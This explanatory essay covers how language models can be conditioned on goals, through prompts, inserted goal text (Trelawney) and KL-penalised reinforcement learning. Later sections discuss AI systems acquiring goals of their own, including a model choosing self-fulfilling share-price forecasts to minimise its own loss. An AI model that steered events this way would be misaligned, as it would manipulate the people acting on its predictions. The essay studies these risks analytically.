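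How well conditioning on a goal works can depend on whether the language model controls the events in the text. If a story has to end with the hero out of debt, the model can make the hero win the lottery. But buying a lottery ticket would be bad advice for a real person in debt. In a conversation, the model doesn't control the other person's replies either, so a model conditioned on successful persuasion will partly imitate weak arguments that worked only because the listener was already willing to agree.

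### When the prompt only states the goal

In these experiments, every record's label matches what it earned, so a record labeled 1 did earn 1. Stating a goal in a language model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the text will reach it, because many texts state a goal that they never reach.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prompted an early GPT-3.5 model with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model generated text stating that there was no single solution and that the problem needed a comprehensive approach. This was a sensible prediction, because an article with that title would probably not contain a solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model generated an introduction stating that the report presented a full solution. The researchers point out that this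 second output predicts an article that claims to solve the problem, which is not necessarily the model's best attempt at solving it.

In the example with steps A and B, suppose that 20% of the texts with a certain title reach G, and that the title gives no other information about the first step. B has probability 0.87 in texts that reach G and 0.04 in texts that don't. After the title, its probability is

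0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.21.

Conditioning on G itself would have given 0.87. Much of what looks like a failure to plan could be a correct prediction about texts that state goals. An author's aim also differs from an outcome. Telling a model that White wants to win a chess game gives it almost no information, because nearly every player wants to, but telling it that White won changes which moves it should expect.

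Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding details to the prompt that a failed attempt would lack, such as a reliable source or later reviews by experts. But the more unlikely the described text is, the more likely it becomes that a model will explain the prompt in some other way. It might treat the prompt as fiction or infer an unexpected author. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a machine in 2022. Training a model to follow instructions also helps, because it gives the model many examples of requests followed by text that fulfils them.

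### Inserting later goals into training text

In ordinary text, a later sentence can serve as a true label for what comes before it, because it is a goal that the document reaches. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in a method called Trelawney. The method copies a piece of later text to an earlier point, between two special markers, and trains the model on an even mixture of altered and unaltered texts. The architecture and the loss stay the same, except that the model doesn't have to predict where the first marker appears. After training, the model can write normally, write its own goal between the markers, or continue from a goal that the user puts there.

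On the path-star task, the inserted goals were nodes from the middle of the path, never the difficult first choice. For the path "12 40 9 22", a training text might read "12, goal 9, 40 9 22". These are the percentages of correct paths for Llama 3.2-1B when the inserted section varied at random:

| Graph | Next token only | Trelawney, writing normally | Trelawney, own goal | Trelawney, goal supplied |
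|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 arms of 10 | 50 | 50 | 91 | 91 |

When the model writes "9" first, it has put part of its plan into the text, and it can then find 40 with one lookup. It is more surprising that the model succeeds when writing normally, because it makes the first choice when the only goal in the text is the one in the question. The inserted nodes probably help because they supply easier versions of the problem, which Frydenlund found the original task lacked. Model size also mattered, as a model with 3 billion parameters solved even the ten-node arms when writing normally, while one with half a billion stayed near chance on them.

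Thankaraj and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter model to trace an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes. On 15-node graphs, accuracy rose from 27% with ordinary training to 48% with Trelawney and normal generation. Accuracy was 51% when the model wrote its own goal and 54% when it was given a true later state of the trace.

For stories, Trelawney was trained on 300,000 simple children's tales with inserted requests, such as "I want the 4th sentence from here to be" followed by that sentence. GPT-4 then judged which stories reached their goals better. It preferred Trelawney's 76.5% of the time and those of an ordinary model with eight worked examples in its prompt 17.3% of the time, and the rest were ties. When neither model had a goal, GPT-4 preferred Trelawney's stories 40% of the time and the ordinary model's 45%, with 14% ties. The training made stories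 easier to steer but did not otherwise improve them.

Reaching a required sentence is also a weaker achievement than preparing for it. In one published example, the required sentence is "The goat looked for another way inside but there was none." Trelawney's story includes it word for word, and GPT-4 described the narrative around it as coherent. But the goat has been trying to reach water in a tree, and nothing earlier in the story mentions getting inside anything, so the story does not prepare for the sentence as backward planning would require.

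The goals in Trelawney come from the true later text. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) instead trained a separate planner to predict the general type of each coming sentence from the text so far. They then conditioned GPT-2 on ten sampled plans of ten sentences each. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 25.32, compared with 25.54 for a planner that looked one sentence ahead and 26.67 for a fixed, uninformative plan. The gain over the fixed plan is 0.05 in loss per token. The planner uses only text that is also available to GPT-2, so ordinary training had left some useful lookahead unlearned in this small model, though not much that would help predict the next token.

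### Reinforcement learning as a form of conditioning

Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, p_ref. They maximise

(average reward r) − β × KL(p, p_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence turns this into

−β × KL(p, p*) + β ln Z, with p*(text) = p_ref(text) × exp(r(text)/β) / Z.

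Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, so the choice of p doesn't affect it. The first term is highest when p is the same as p*, so the best possible model is p*. Writing R for r/β gives

p ∝ p_ref × exp(R).

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Conditioning is the special case in which exp(R) is 1 for texts that reach G and 0 for all others. The new model then produces only texts that reach G, in their original relative proportions, and 13% of them still start with A.

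An ordinary reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure approximates this. In the example, success rises from 6.9% to 17% with β = 1 and to 99.9% with β = 0.1. Without any penalty, the objective no longer depends on the proportions of different successful texts, so a model that wrote one successful text over and over would be optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and Wang and colleagues observed it when policy gradient training reduced their model to a single path for each pair of nodes.

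Generating the conditioned texts one token at a time requires a value for every prefix s. Blondel and colleagues give the same optimum. When R encodes only whether the text reaches G, their soft value recursion yields ln P(G | s), the log probability that the original model reaches G from s. This value has a clear meaning because someone has specified the goal and the original model's probabilities fix the constants.

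A program can also condition a model without teaching it to estimate P(G | s). The program lets the original model write complete texts and discards those that fail. Korbak and colleagues describe this as the simplest case of sampling from the target distribution, and the texts that remain follow that distribution exactly. With a success rate of 6.9%, the method takes about 14 attempts per success. At one success in a billion it is impractical, and a model that can estimate P(G | s) as it writes has a large advantage.

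The match between reinforcement learning and conditioning also depends on the model writing the whole text. When chance decides part of the outcome, reinforcement learning averages over the chance, so it doesn't favour a bad action just because it sometimes turns out well. Given a choice between Paster's safe action and the gamble that loses 2.5 on average, the best penalised policy with β = 1 gambles about 3% of the time, while a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time.

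*Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise interprets training on human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. These results describe the best distribution of outputs, but two different mechanisms could produce it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore leave open whether preference training yields a predictor conditioned in a particular way or an agent that pursues the reward. The two could behave alike on the training prompts but differently on others.

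### Goals that come from the context

The goal G in the formula comes from the prompt or the training signal, not from the model. According to the simulators view, language models in general have no goals of their own. A pretrained model predicts the text of whatever author the context suggests, and any goals in the output belong to that author. Hubinger and colleagues similarly treat models as predictors of the world. They argue that a good predictor can be steered towards many aims, and that prediction is an unusually simple aim to learn because most of the difficulty lies in modelling the world.

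This explains why the same model can argue both sides of a case or play both sides of a chess game. It also suggests testing a model's preference by changing the context to imply an author who lacks it. If the preference disappears, the context was supplying it, but if it persists across such changes, that would be evidence of a goal in the model.

Hubinger and colleagues also give the main reason for doubt. People plan over long periods, so a model that predicts them well probably has the machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses it only for prediction. Later training could lead the model to use that machinery directly. A model rewarded for being helpful might begin by predicting a helpful person and end up keeping only the machinery that works out how to get the result.

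### Does training favour predictable futures?

Ordinary pretraining gives a language model no reason to steer events towards whatever is easy to predict, even if its only aim is accurate prediction, because its predictions can't change the training text. Distorting one prediction raises the loss on that token and makes no later token easier to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that this is less conclusive than it seems. Training didn't reward the model for exploiting the effects of its predictions, but it didn't teach the model to ignore them either, so its behaviour once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalises. In their example, investors trade on a model's forecasts of share prices. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls.

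Suppose that announcing a fall makes a fall 95% likely, while announcing a rise makes a rise only 60% likely. Both forecasts would tend to come true, but with well-calibrated probabilities the average loss would be 0.20 for the fall and 0.67 for the rise. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise its own loss would announce the fall. Hubinger and colleagues worry that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones. They consider asking for predictions about a world in which nobody reads the forecast, but they are pessimistic about this remedy because other predictive systems might still react.

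Their argument shows that pretraining leaves this behaviour possible, but not that models do it. To steer in this way, a model would have to choose among self-confirming predictions as well as estimate what is likely. Whenever it tried this on fixed text, its accuracy fell. The worry is more pressing for models that developers reward for the consequences of their outputs.

### Looking ahead within a single prediction

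*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* is a discussion between two forum users, habryka and dxu, about how much goal-directed computation can go into predicting a single token. In dxu's account, a system represents a goal when specifying the outcome is simpler than listing all the acceptable routes to it. Fixed rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, but more complicated situations need more rules, and working from the outcome becomes simpler.

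dxu's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learns to imitate the move probabilities that a search process produces. In a single pass, the network outputs probabilities for the next move only. But the search took later moves into account, so a network that matches it closely probably does some lookahead itself. Human text is similar because people with goals chose the words, so the training data for P(a | s) already reflect many authors' estimates of what would work.

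In reply, habryka points out that a single pass has a fixed amount of computation, whereas most kinds of search repeat a step many times. A network that imitates a search would therefore stop improving at some point, while the search could continue. This limits what a model can do in one prediction, but dxu answers that a brain can't do much in half a second either, and that people also reason by repeating short steps. A language model can repeat steps by writing them down.

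Another objection, from habryka, is that people learn which lines of thought lead nowhere from the results of long efforts, but a model trained to imitate their text gets no such feedback on its own mistakes. It may therefore make the same mistake every time. It also won't pick up tricks that only a language model needs, such as regularly restating a problem so that the problem stays within the text the model can still see.

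But habryka also thinks that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach that trick. On this view, a model could use much of its machinery for predicting the next token to complete a whole task, with little extra training. Neither of them could say how easily such skills transfer, and habryka found the argument hard to make explicit. If they do transfer easily, a base model that never pursues a goal of its own could become one that does with only a little more training.
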